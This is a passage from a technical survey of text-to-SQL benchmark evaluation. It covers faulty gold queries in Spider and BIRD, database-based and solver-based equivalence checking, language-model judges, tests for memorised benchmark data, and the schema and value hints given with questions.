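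Pourreza and Rafiei counted 255 gold queries of this kind in BIRD's development set and 171 in Spider's. Including other constructions whose output can depend on an arbitrary choice among rows brings the totals to 21% and 23% of the questions. Their 18.2% for BIRD's training set likewise covers queries that ties could affect, whether or not they are known to be wrong.

To measure the effect, they rewrote the affected gold queries, mostly to return all tied rows, and scored the new versions as if a system had produced them. The rewritten queries are at least as good as the originals, so a fair rule would have given them full marks. The set with the rewritten queries scored 92.3% on Spider and 96.9% on BIRD, so only about 48 of the 252 rewritten BIRD queries returned a different result, probably because real ties are rare in BIRD's data.

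They also took the 102 Spider development questions that both DIN-SQL and T5-large with PICARD had failed. DIN-SQL prompts GPT-4, while T5-large with PICARD is an older model fine-tuned on Spider's training questions. The two researchers judged both systems' queries and the gold query without knowing which was which. The published percentages fit the 98 questions on which they agreed, and on those they accepted 80 of DIN-SQL's queries, 66 of the gold queries and 25 of T5's.

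The result is better evidence that many queries recorded as failures were not failures than that DIN-SQL had overtaken the annotators, though the paper describes it as surpassing the gold queries. The sample contains only questions on which two systems had disagreed with the gold query, which is where faulty gold queries are most likely to turn up. DIN-SQL was also the judges' own system, and they may have recognised its style.

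### Running both queries on many databases

The oldest way to reduce false matches is to test queries on more databases. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) built a set of databases for each gold query in Spider's development set.

1. They made altered copies of the gold query, each with one change, such as `>` in place of `>=`, a different number or a missing condition. There were 94 of these "neighbours" per query on average.
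2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each schema, which respected the column types and the links between tables. They mixed in values from the gold query and values close to them. If the query asks for people aged 34 or over, for example, some rows should have ages of 33, 34 and 35.
3. They went through the random databases and kept one only if it separated the gold query from a neighbour that no database kept so far had separated.

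This left an average of 42 databases per query. A system's query has to return the same result as the gold query on all of them. Spider's original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the gold query. The random databases failed to distinguish less than 1%, and most of those were equivalent to the gold query.

Zhong's team then re-scored 21 submissions to the Spider leaderboard. Scoring on the original database alone had inflated their accuracy by 6.5 points on average and by 9.0 at worst. On the hardest questions, the average inflation was 11.0 points. Spider adopted the method, and its leaderboard now reports accuracy on these test suites as execution accuracy. BIRD, which came out three years later, uses a single database for each question, though a much larger one.

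The method works best against mistakes that resemble the neighbours, but a language model can write a wrong query with a quite different structure. Chen and colleagues describe an example in their 2025 paper on ParSEval, where a question asks for the players with the highest rating. The gold query returns every player whose rating nobody exceeds, while the wrong one sorts the ratings and keeps only the first. A database generated by Zhong's method had no tie at the top, so the wrong query passed.

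### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database, so one database on which their results differ proves that they aren't equivalent. A program that tried every database in order of size would eventually find such a counterexample if one existed, but would otherwise never stop.

No program can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether they are equivalent. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether some finite set of tables makes it true. SQL can express any such statement as a query that returns a row exactly when the statement is true. A perfect equivalence checker could compare that query with one that never returns anything, which would settle whether any tables make the statement true. Every practical checker must therefore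 limit the queries it accepts, or sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

*SpotIt* considers only small databases, with at most five rows per table, and treats every cell as an unknown. It translates each query into logical constraints on its result, adds the constraint that the two results differ, and passes these constraints to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy them or proves that there are none. For the shop's two queries, the solver would prove that they agree when each table has only one row. With two rows, it would find a database like version B. SpotIt then runs both queries on the database it found to check that the results differ.

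The SpotIt team collected ten systems' answers to 1,533 of BIRD's development questions and searched for a counterexample to each answer that BIRD's official rule had accepted. The search could handle 94% to 97% of those accepted answers.

| System | Official EX (%) | Rank | EX after the search (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B model | 71.32 | 1 | 58.80 | 3 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 2 | 59.84 | 1 |
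| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 3 | 55.87 | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 4 | 59.45 | 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B model | 69.17 | 5 | 58.54 | 4 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67 | 6 | 56.58 | 5 |
| OmniSQL | 66.88 | 7 | 54.69 | 7 |
| GSR | 66.49 | 8 | 54.56 | 8 |
| CHESS | 63.62 | 9 | 52.87 | 9 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43 | 10 | 51.37 | 10 |

Every system's score fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 points. Testing each system on the counterexamples found for the others lowered its score by up to one more point.

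The losses greatly overstate how many wrong answers had passed, because a counterexample shows that two queries differ but not which one is wrong. The team examined 50 of the counterexamples for the 32B version of CSC-SQL. The gold query was at fault in 64% of them and the system's query in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in the other 10%. One gold query looks for patients with an abnormal level of an antibody, using the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the second half of the condition does nothing, and patients with the borderline value `+-` count as abnormal. The mistake doesn't change the answer on BIRD's data.

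If the 26% holds for all of CSC-SQL's lost answers, about three of its 12.5 lost points came from wrong queries that had passed by luck. Because the 26% comes from only 50 cases, the true figure could be from two to five points. In another 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the official test with queries that differed from the gold query. The team blamed the gold query in 31 of them, the question in three and the systems in two.

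A counterexample is also fair only if its data could occur. If the shop allowed only one order per customer, version B could not exist and the missing DISTINCT would do no harm. ParSEval, a tool by Chen and colleagues, lets users set such integrity rules, including which columns identify a row and how tables link, and choose whether repeated rows count. It splits a query into its operations, such as filtering, joining and grouping, and lists the situations that each one can meet. For the shop, these would include an order outside 2025 and a customer with two orders. A solver then fills in rows that produce each situation within the rules. Chen and colleagues report that ParSEval exposed at least 8% more non-equivalent query pairs than earlier test generators and ran 21 times faster.

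Some common-sense rules, however, are not written into the schema. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table of basketball games with both teams' scores and a column for whether team A won. A random database can contain a game that A won with the lower score, and a sensible query that compares the scores would then fail. SpotIt's search can produce impossible data in the same way, so some of its counterexamples may never matter to a user.

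Whether two queries are equivalent also depends on the database software. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, compare a query that uses `AVG(age)` with one that divides `SUM(age)` by `COUNT(age)`. For ages 20 and 21, SQLite returns 20.5 and 20, while MySQL returns 20.5 for both and SQL Server returns 20 for both. Their tool, SQLWitness, doesn't need to model these differences because it generates small databases and runs the queries on the actual software. It can miss counterexamples, but it takes only 0.12 seconds per pair on average. Checking a full set of answers to BIRD's development questions would take about three minutes, so running time is no longer a good reason to rely on one database.

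### A language model as judge

Testing on more databases doesn't reduce false mismatches, because the gold query remains the standard. It can even add some, since a correct query may match a faulty gold query on the original data but not on the new data. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to judge whether each query answers the question.

FLEX first runs the predicted query and the gold query. If the results match, a language model receives the question, the schema, any evidence and both queries, and looks for mistakes such as an unnecessary filter or badly handled ties. It isn't given the results, because identical results made it too likely to accept a query. If the results differ, the model receives them too, and judges whether the difference is acceptable or the gold query is wrong.

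Kim and colleagues tested execution accuracy on 200 answers that two systems gave to BIRD questions. Half of the answers matched the gold result. Three SQL experts judged the answers and settled their disagreements. They rejected 21 of the 100 answers that execution accuracy had accepted, and accepted 17 of the 100 that it had rejected. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 between execution accuracy and the experts. It was 0.87 between the experts and FLEX, a scoring method that used GPT-4o as the judge.

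The team then used FLEX to re-score 50 published systems on the development sets of Spider and BIRD. Scores rose by 2.6 points on average on both, from which the team concluded that execution accuracy mostly underestimates systems. The experts' verdicts suggest the opposite for BIRD. SuperSQL, one of the two systems in the sample, had an execution accuracy of 57.4%. If 79% of its accepted answers and 17% of its rejected ones were right, its true score would be

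$$0.79 \times 57.4 + 0.17 \times 42.6 \approx 52.6\%$$

with a margin of five or six points for the small sample. FLEX gave it 64.1%. The likely reason is that GPT-4o was a lenient judge of matching answers. It agreed with the experts on 99 of the 100 answers that didn't match the gold result, but on only 88 of those that did.

FLEX also still depends on the gold query, and its kappa fell to 0.29 without it. *ROSE* (2026) argues that such judges can therefore penalise valid alternatives, and proposes using the gold query only to challenge the system's answer. Newer models may judge better than GPT-4o did, but *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found that judges can still invent criteria when they see result rows, and that hiding the rows fixes this. One of its judges also caught every faulty gold query the team had identified in BIRD's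 financial questions, so such judges may be more useful for auditing benchmarks than for scoring systems.

### Which systems the faults favour

False matches seem to affect most systems to a similar degree. Zhong and colleagues compared the ranking of the 21 Spider submissions on one database with their ranking on the test suites. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.98, which means that only about two of the 210 pairs of systems changed order. On the hardest questions it was 0.82, or about 19 pairs. *SpotIt* re-scored ten BIRD systems, and Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.88. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 after they corrected the questions and answers.

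The search doesn't lower every system's score by quite the same amount, though. Alpha-SQL and GenaSQL-1 were two questions apart before the search, which rejected 57 more of Alpha-SQL's answers than of GenaSQL-1's, too large a difference to attribute to chance. On 135 Spider 2.0 questions, SpotIt found counterexamples for 16 of the 46 OmniSQL answers that had passed the official test, but for only eight of GPT-5's 57. It could analyse only about half to three-fifths of those answers, mainly because many Spider 2.0 queries use SQL features that it doesn't support.

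False mismatches affect systems less evenly. In Pourreza and Rafiei's blind test, crediting the answers that the judges accepted would add 7.7 points to DIN-SQL's score on Spider's development set but only 2.4 to T5's. T5 had learned from Spider's training queries, and its mistakes with ties and grouping closely matched those in the gold queries.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger group. Systems that prompt a general language model scored clearly higher under FLEX, but the scores of open models fine-tuned for the task hardly changed. SuperSQL rose by 6.7 points and went from third to first on BIRD, while the 7B version of CodeS, a fine-tuned model, fell by 1.3. Both kinds of system had similar rates of false matches, but the fine-tuned ones had fewer false mismatches, presumably because they had learned which columns the annotators tend to return and in what order. In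 *LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023), by contrast, three systems that all prompt a general model ranked in the same order when scored by a language model instead of by execution accuracy.

The eight-point difference between SuperSQL and CodeS is the largest relative shift in any of these comparisons. The rise on BIRD between July 2023 and September 2025 was about 27 points, more than three times as large, so the scoring rule alone is very unlikely to explain it. The rule could explain a lead of a few points, particularly when the leader trained on the benchmark's own queries and its rival did not.

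## Tests for memorised benchmark material

Even with a clean answer key and a better scoring rule, a system could score well by recalling a benchmark's queries instead of working them out. Language models learn largely from web pages and code repositories, which contain the original benchmark downloads with their gold queries and database files, copies inside other projects, and worked examples in papers and tutorials. A company that collects so much text can include this material in its training data unintentionally.

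Through contamination, a model may learn which tables a database contains and how they link, even if it doesn't copy any queries. This makes questions about that database easier, including newly written ones.

Outsiders can only look for signs of contamination, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data. The usual method is to change something that should matter only to a model that has seen the benchmark, such as the databases or the wording of the questions. The weakness of nearly all these tests is that the change may also have made the task harder for other reasons.

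### A look-alike of Spider

In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and needed databases it could not have seen. In their view, a new benchmark built from Kaggle or Wikipedia tables would not solve this, because a model may already have read the tables, and hidden test sets can have the same weakness. So they wrote a new benchmark, Termite, by hand, with ten databases and 202 questions. They distribute it encrypted, along with the key. This should keep it out of automated web collections but would not stop anyone who wanted to train on it.

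Termite also had to be as hard as Spider's development set. Its databases are about the same size, averaging 4.0 tables to Spider's 4.2, and its questions follow Spider's four levels of difficulty. As a further check, ten people who knew SQL answered 20 questions from each benchmark by choosing the right query out of three. They averaged 94% on Termite and 91% on Spider. This is limited evidence that the two are equally hard, because choosing among three queries is much easier than writing one, and scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear.

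The first experiment tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the databases. Ranaldi's team hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the sample rows and asked the model to fill the gaps. It restored 33.4% of the names on Spider and 13.2% on Termite. Some names are easy to guess from the other columns, so only the difference between the two figures is a sign of exposure. Results varied a lot by database. Of the 19 Spider databases with published scores, GPT-3.5 restored every hidden name in two and none in six. It also restored none in six of ten Termite databases. The 20-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Seven Termite databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` and `voli`. If their column names are Italian too, they would have been harder to guess for that reason alone.

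The team then had GPT-3.5 write queries and scored them with Zhong and colleagues' test suites for Spider. In a second round, they removed the declared links between tables and, again, the sample rows. They expected a model that had memorised a database to write correct queries without this information. The table gives the average accuracy across databases, in percent.

| Difficulty | Spider | Spider, links and rows removed | Termite | Termite, links and rows removed |
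|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 91.1 | 74.0 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 72.7 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 22.7 |
| Extra-hard | 30.9 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

When given the full database description, GPT-3.5 was more accurate on Spider than on Termite by 16 points on easy questions, 10 on medium and 20 on hard, but equally accurate on extra-hard questions. Accuracy again varied widely between databases, ranging from 0% to 67% on Termite's hard questions, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The gaps on easy and hard questions are each a little over twice their standard error, while the gap on medium questions is only slightly larger than its standard error.

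The effect of removing the links is harder to interpret. On easy questions, Termite's score fell 12 points and Spider's did not fall. By Spider's definition an easy question involves only one table, so the missing links can't be the reason, but the missing sample rows might be. Termite has about five easy questions per database, so 12 points is roughly six answers, four of them in two databases. On hard questions, Termite's score fell 5.7 points and Spider's fell 0.1, but Termite's score changed in only three of its ten databases, falling in two and rising in one. On medium questions, Spider's score fell slightly more than Termite's.

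Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination led to overestimates of GPT-3.5's ability. Their results make it likely that the model had seen Spider's databases. How much this raised its score is much less clear, since Termite may be harder for a language model in ways the human test could not detect. The main experiments cover only GPT-3.5, though a small pilot with GPT-4 pointed the same way.

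### Rewording the questions

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) kept the existing databases and reworded the questions. A model that relies on remembered wording should do worse as the wording moves further from the original. The Oracle AI team tested this on the development sets of Spider, BIRD, and two conversational benchmarks that reuse Spider's databases, SParC and CoSQL.

1. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, with the gold query and the schema in its prompt.
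2. A program drew the parse tree of each sentence, which records which word depends on which, and counted how many words it had to insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. "How many singers do we have?" and "How many singers are recorded in the database?" share their first three words and differ in the rest of the tree.
3. The team ranked the paraphrases from 1 (closest to the original) to 10, and used a measure of similarity in meaning to discard poor ones.
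4. Six models answered both the originals and the paraphrases: GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, two sizes of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, and two Llama models from Meta.

On Spider, every model lost accuracy from the first paraphrase rank on, and the losses exceeded 10 points by ranks 8 to 10. On SParC and CoSQL, accuracy held steady for the closest paraphrases and then declined. On BIRD, scores hardly changed.

The team measured the trend with Kendall's rank correlation, or tau, which is −1 if accuracy falls with every step up in rank. Tau averaged −0.89 on Spider, −0.76 on SParC, −0.71 on CoSQL and −0.35 on BIRD. Ten ranks make 45 pairs, so the more distant paraphrase did worse in about 43 pairs on Spider and about 30 on BIRD. Tau measures how steady a decline is, not how large it is. On BIRD, the confidence interval included zero for five of the six models.

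Safarzadeh and colleagues report that the longer a benchmark has been online, the more its scores depend on the original wording. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Three of the four benchmarks share their databases, so the correlation is close to a comparison between Spider and BIRD, which differ in much more than age.

The paraphrases also differed between the two benchmarks. One BIRD question asks about schools "under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District". Most of its published paraphrases instead ask for schools with a "DOC" value or code of 52, which is the column and value that the query needs. This value leakage would offset any loss from the new wording, and it may be why most models did slightly better on BIRD's closest paraphrases than on the original questions. Another BIRD question asks how many active and closed District Community Day Schools there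 are in Alpine County, and all ten paraphrases leave out the type of school. A correct answer to these paraphrases then differs from the gold answer, unless the gold query also ignores the type.

BIRD's evidence sentences probably helped too. Safarzadeh and colleagues don't mention them when describing the method, but they do note that the code 52 comes from the evidence, and the query written for the original question uses that code although the question doesn't contain it. The evidence was therefore very likely in the prompt, and it presumably stayed the same while the question changed, which would have given the models a fixed link between each BIRD question and its columns. Spider has no evidence sentences.

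Some of the loss on Spider comes from paraphrases that ask for something different from the original. One original question asks for a list of the countries that singers over 20 come from, but its eighth-ranked paraphrase asks how many countries there are, so a correct count scores zero. Annotators compared 300 paraphrases with their originals and judged over 85% to be equivalent. This share did not fall with rank, so changes in meaning can explain a constant loss but not one that grows with rank. Spider's questions also often repeat column names, which helps models, and paraphrasing can remove those names. However, GPT-5 could see the schema and may have kept many of the names when paraphrasing, and the team found the key words intact in the failures it inspected.

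The size of the drop also depended on the paraphrasing model. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the Spider paraphrases, three models lost between 6.2 and 8.0 points at rank 10, noticeably less than with GPT-5's versions. These losses still show that the models depend on Spider's wording, which could be due to memorisation or to ordinary sensitivity to wording. Safarzadeh and colleagues argue that ordinary sensitivity would have lowered the BIRD scores too, but this is not convincing because BIRD's paraphrases and evidence contain so much of the answer.

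The result on BIRD is therefore weak evidence that these six models, released in 2024 or 2025, had not memorised it. It is not evidence about later models, which learned from more recent copies of the web, made when BIRD had been online for longer.

### Answering without the database

In *LuthorSQL*, Ibrahim Memon and colleagues tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, much more directly. They gave it a question and the database's name, with no schema and no way to run a query. For example, the gold query for BIRD's question about state special schools uses a column called `Enrollment (K-12)`. Without the schema, a model would have to guess that name or remember it.

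| Question set | Questions | Correct without the schema | Gold query reproduced word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 500 | 86.2% | 58.4% |
| KaggleDBQA test set | 185 | 79.5% | 53.0% |
| BIRD training questions, eight databases | 348 | 79.3% | 48.3% |

Spider-Realistic is a version of Spider's development questions that mentions fewer column names. The query comparison ignored differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. Opus even reproduced the short names the annotators had given tables.

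In a second test, the team cut 100 questions from each set in half and asked for the missing words. Opus completed 91 of the 100 Mini-Dev questions word for word when the prompt named the dataset and 25 when it did not, which skill at SQL could not explain.

Memon's team also ran Opus on three of the sets as an agent that could query the database. It did no better, scoring 92.7% on Spider-Realistic, 76.2% on KaggleDBQA and 80.2% on the BIRD training questions. So for this model, these benchmarks can't distinguish the ability to work with a database from the ability to remember one.

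Older models seem to have memorised much less. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that 4.2% to 5.6% of the queries that open models from 2024 wrote for BIRD's development questions matched the gold query exactly, as did 2.3% to 2.4% for two CodeLlama models from 2023. These models could see the schema, which affects the comparison. When Opus could query the database, 20.9% of its answers on the development set matched the gold query, compared with 58.4% on Mini-Dev without the database. A model that can look at the tables often writes its own version of a query it could have reproduced from memory. Counting exact matches in an ordinary run can therefore badly understate how much a model has memorised, and the low figures for the 2024 models don't rule out contamination.

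Memorisation may also help models on the corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-SQL keeps 418 of the 498 original gold queries, so memorising BIRD to the extent Opus has would give a model an advantage on most of the benchmark.

### How much the memorised answers matter

A model that remembers an answer may also be able to work it out, so Memon and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether Opus still did well when recall could not help.

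In one test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from a different company than Opus, renamed every table and column in eight BIRD databases and reworded the questions. On 177 questions, Opus scored 72.9% with the new names and 72.3% with the old ones, a difference of one question. Renaming prevents Opus from copying a memorised gold query exactly, but it could still reproduce the query's structure, such as which kind of table to join and what to count. Opus was also given candidate answers from the small LuthorSQL model, which builds on a model trained on these questions.

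The other test used eight databases that the team built from public data dated July 2026 or later, after Opus's training ended. They cover subjects such as earthquakes, house sales and the 2026 football World Cup. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and the team removed 13 that the checkers judged wrong. Opus answered 97.4% of the remaining 227 correctly, or 92.1% if the 13 are counted as failures. The questions are easier than BIRD's because they often name the columns or codes needed. Even so, the result shows that Opus can write correct queries for databases it has never seen, at least when the question is clear.

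Memorised answers may also have raised Opus's score on BIRD. Opus scored 84.0% on the development set with the original gold queries, but the same answers scored only 77.3% against the BIRD team's 2025 corrections. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the corrections also reworded some questions and Opus had answered the old wording. The small LuthorSQL model's score fell too, from 59.4% to 55.7%. The corrections changed the gold result on 83 questions. Opus, with the small model's suggestions in its prompt, matched the old result on 39 of them and the new one on 26, while the small model alone matched the old result on 15 and the new one on 24. Memorisation would lead a model to favour answers that the annotators later withdrew, but 83 questions are too few to settle whether that happened here, and neither split is statistically significant.

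The Spider and BIRD leaderboards score systems on hidden test questions, so memorised development questions cannot explain the main rise in scores. Systems could still benefit from public data behind the hidden databases or from habits learned from the published gold queries. Scores on the public questions deserve more suspicion, especially in announcements of new models.

### Benchmarks that change

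*BIRD Obfuscation* disguises existing benchmark material to test whether models have memorised it. It contains 6,743 BIRD questions over 57 databases, in four versions. The first keeps the original names. The second translates table and column names into French, German, Spanish or Mandarin, except in a control group of databases that stay in English. The third adds 1,486 columns and 162 copied tables with subtly wrong data, and the fourth combines both changes. Researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question across all four versions, which avoids the Termite study's difficulty of matching two sets of questions. However, foreign names may make a database harder to understand, so a lower score on the translated version would not prove that the model had relied on memory.

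Another way to deal with memorisation is to keep writing new questions. BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) pairs each release with a hidden test set, which then becomes the public development set of the next release. The rules a model must apply, such as how a business defines a measure, can also change between releases, so a remembered definition may give the wrong answer.

The first release, in May 2025, had 270 tasks over 18 databases. The second, in September 2025, added 600 tasks over 22 more databases, and the third, in March 2026, had 480 tasks over databases of about 1,000 columns each. The tasks are harder than BIRD's. In the first release, one-third of the tasks require the system to change the database instead of reading from it, and others require it to combine several definitions from a supplied knowledge base.

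By March 2026 the leaderboard covered the 870 tasks of the first two releases. Some of the scores for models without an agent around them were:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 does far worse here than the 70.9% that Google's comparison gave it on BIRD, but the tasks differ too much for that gap to measure contamination. Comparing models on these tasks is more useful. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, before any of the tasks were public, so o3-mini's ten-point gain over GPT-4o can't come from having seen them.

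The same isn't certain for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, after both releases. The benchmark is contamination-free, as the BIRD Team describes it, only for models trained before a release or tested on its hidden part. The public tasks become less reliable as a test with each new model, and only the hidden questions or the next release can replace them.

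## Tests that remove the hints given with the questions

A system that has never seen a benchmark can still get help from the input it receives with each question. That input can reveal which tables or columns the gold query uses (schema leakage), or the stored values, conditions or formulas the query contains (value leakage). Researchers measure both by removing the help and scoring systems again.

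One Spider question asks how many concerts took place in the stadium with "the highest capacity". This is an example of schema leakage, because the database has a column called `capacity` that a program can find by matching the word. If the question asked about the stadium that holds the most people, the program would have to connect that phrase to `capacity`.

One example of value leakage is a BIRD question about the highest "eligible free rate" for K-12 students in Alameda County's schools. Its evidence sentence defines the rate as `Free Meal Count (K-12)` divided by `Enrollment (K-12)`. Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIVER* that the gold query uses the same expression, both to calculate its answer and to sort the schools. The system still has to find the right table, filter by county and keep the top row. The evidence sentence also names two columns, so it leaks part of the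 schema.

### Questions that repeat the column names

Spider's student annotators wrote their questions with the tables in front of them. Yu and colleagues had also spelled out abbreviated column names, which made exact matches between the questions and the column names more likely. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) reports that 39.2% of Spider's development questions name every column that the gold query compares with a value. In eight older datasets, each about a single subject, the share ranges from zero to 11.4%.

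Deng's team built Spider-Realistic to remove matches between the wording of the questions and the column names. They took 508 of the more complex development questions, whose gold queries compare a column with a value or sort by a column. The first author deleted or reworded the names of those columns by hand, for instance by dropping "by age" from a request for singers from oldest to youngest. The gold queries stayed the same, and the questions still name the columns to return. After the edits, only 1.8% of the questions name every compared column.

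RAT-SQL, the leading system at the time, scored 72.3% on Spider's development set and 62.1% on Spider-Realistic. The ten-point gap overstates the effect of the rewording, because the 508 questions in Spider-Realistic were probably harder than average even before they were rewritten.

*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by keeping the whole development set. Four graduate students replaced words that refer to tables, columns or values with synonyms, such as "nation" for "country" and "number of people" for "population". The resulting benchmark, Spider-Syn, changes about one word or phrase per question. RAT-SQL with BERT, a pretrained language model, fell from 69.7% to 48.2% on the measure that compares queries clause by clause. Three systems without BERT lost between 25 and 29 points. RAT-SQL made most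 of its new mistakes in choosing which columns to return or group by, and many fewer in writing conditions.

Some of the synonyms are inexact. In one question "dog" became "puppy", but the gold query still searches for `dog` because the database has no separate entry for puppies. Gan and colleagues accepted such changes as long as the original query remained the sensible answer.

They also added alternative names to the schema without retraining the model. Accuracy recovered to 62.6% with the same synonyms that the students had put into the questions, and to 56.0% when a program chose synonyms by word similarity, without using the students' list. The second result, which regained 7.8 of the 21.5 lost points, is a fairer guide to how well a synonym list prepared in advance would work.

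For *Dr.Spider*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rephrase 100 Spider questions, giving them only a short description of each database so that they would not know the schema. Of the 500 rephrasings, 270 kept the original meaning. The team sorted these by what had changed, used a language model to write more of each kind, and had SQL experts select the final questions. Other parts of the benchmark alter the database, or change the query and the question together. Dr.Spider has 17 test sets and about 15,000 pairs of original and altered items.

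The table shows the accuracy of PICARD, the best system on Spider at the time, before and after some of the changes. The last column gives the accuracy Nan and colleagues report on the altered items for CodeS-15B, an open model from 2023 fine-tuned on Spider.

| What changed | PICARD before (%) | PICARD after (%) | CodeS-15B after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence reworded, key terms kept | 79.6 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
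| Synonyms for column names in the question | 71.0 | 57.2 | 64.7 |
| Synonyms for values in the question | 72.5 | 53.0 | 71.9 |
| Synonyms for column names in the database | 73.0 | 56.5 | 66.9 |
| Same data stored in a different form | 88.7 | 43.7 | 47.6 |
| Average of all 17 test sets | 76.6 | 65.9 | 75.1 |

In the first row, which serves as a control, rewording that left the key terms alone lowered PICARD's accuracy by about one point. Replacing the column names lowered it by 14. General sensitivity to wording, the usual objection to paraphrase tests for memorisation, therefore can't explain the larger loss. PICARD lost half its accuracy when the database stored the same facts differently, for example as a year of birth instead of an age.

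CodeS-15B scores 5.6 points higher than PICARD on Spider's development set and 9.2 points higher on the Dr.Spider average. Its lead is larger where words are harder to match, so better word matching cannot account for all of the gain on Spider. When a database stores its data in a different form, CodeS-15B does only slightly better than PICARD.

Systems built on newer models also lose accuracy when a question leaves out knowledge needed to answer it. Spider-DK is a set of 535 altered Spider questions of this kind. Nan and colleagues tested two systems that prompt GPT-4o. DAIL-SQL scored 83.3% on Spider's development set and 69.7% on Spider-DK, and DIN-SQL scored 82.9% and 55.9%.

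These benchmarks are less useful for testing the strongest current models. In their tests for *LuthorSQL*, Memon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 can answer nearly all of Spider-Realistic's questions without seeing the schema. All of these variants come from Spider's public development questions, and most change the gold queries only slightly or not at all, so a model that memorised Spider has an advantage on them too. Researchers still use them to test robustness, as in *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025), *LEAF-SQL* (2026) and *SQLoom* (2026). *SQLSpace* (2025) notes that people design the alterations by hand, at considerable cost, and may miss weaknesses they did not think to test.

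### Evidence sentences that contain part of the query

BIRD's evidence sentences contain stronger hints than Spider's wording does. Li and colleagues report that 70.1% of BIRD's questions need an explanation of stored values, such as which code stands for a type of school. About a quarter need a calculation, and about a quarter need knowledge of the subject.

Experts checked that each question and its evidence together were enough to produce the gold query, and corrected the evidence when they were not. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per question, but it means the team deliberately completed the hints while knowing the answer.

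Nan and colleagues compared the words in each evidence sentence of BIRD's development set with the words in the gold query, and described the leakage as severe. But overlap alone is weak proof of leakage, because a good data dictionary would also contain the column names and codes that a query needs, so their training experiment is more informative.

Three sizes of CodeS were fine-tuned on BIRD's training questions, either with or without the evidence sentences. The models trained with evidence scored well when the test included it, and much worse once the leaked answers were gone. The table gives the models' accuracy on the development set, in percent.

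| Model | Trained with evidence, tested with it | Trained with evidence, tested without leakage | Trained without evidence, tested without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 50.5 | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| CodeS-3B | 55.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| CodeS-7B | 57.2 | 41.7 | 45.0 |

The 7B model trained with hints lost 15.5 points when the hints were removed. A model of the same size that had never relied on hints scored 3.3 points higher without them, so about a fifth of the loss came from learning to depend on the hints. The other 12 points came from losing the information they contained.

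Models can also misread the hints. Li and colleagues examined 500 of ChatGPT's wrong answers on BIRD and attributed 17.6% of them to misunderstood evidence. In one case, ChatGPT copied the formula `DIVIDE(SUM(spent), COUNT(spent))` into its query, although BIRD's database software has no `DIVIDE` function. A system therefore learns partly how to read BIRD's own notation when it learns on BIRD, which is little use elsewhere.

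### Scores without the evidence

In the original BIRD paper, Li and colleagues tested models with and without the hints, which the benchmark calls evidence, but few later developers have done the same. Yun and Lee (2025), in *SEED*, found that 29 of the top 30 entries on the BIRD leaderboard used the evidence. Nan and colleagues found that only five of 52 leaderboard methods reported a score without it, and the best of these ranked 33rd.

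Two research groups have therefore run published systems with and without the hints. Yun and Lee, at Seoul National University, ran the three systems listed for them below on three different OpenAI models. Chen, Fu and colleagues, at Alibaba's mapping company Amap, ran every system on Qwen-Plus (*Companion Agents*, 2026). The table combines both groups' results with those of Li and colleagues. Scores are for the development set unless noted.

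| System | Tested by | Without evidence (%) | With evidence (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Li and colleagues | 30.9 | 46.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4, hidden test set | Li and colleagues | 34.9 | 54.9 | 20.0 |
| Human annotators, hidden test set | Li and colleagues | 72.4 | 93.0 | 20.6 |
| DAIL-SQL with GPT-4 | Yun and Lee | 35.5 | 56.3 | 20.9 |
| CHESS with GPT-4o mini | Yun and Lee | 54.7 | 63.0 | 8.4 |
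| RSL-SQL with GPT-4o | Yun and Lee | 54.5 | 65.8 | 11.3 |
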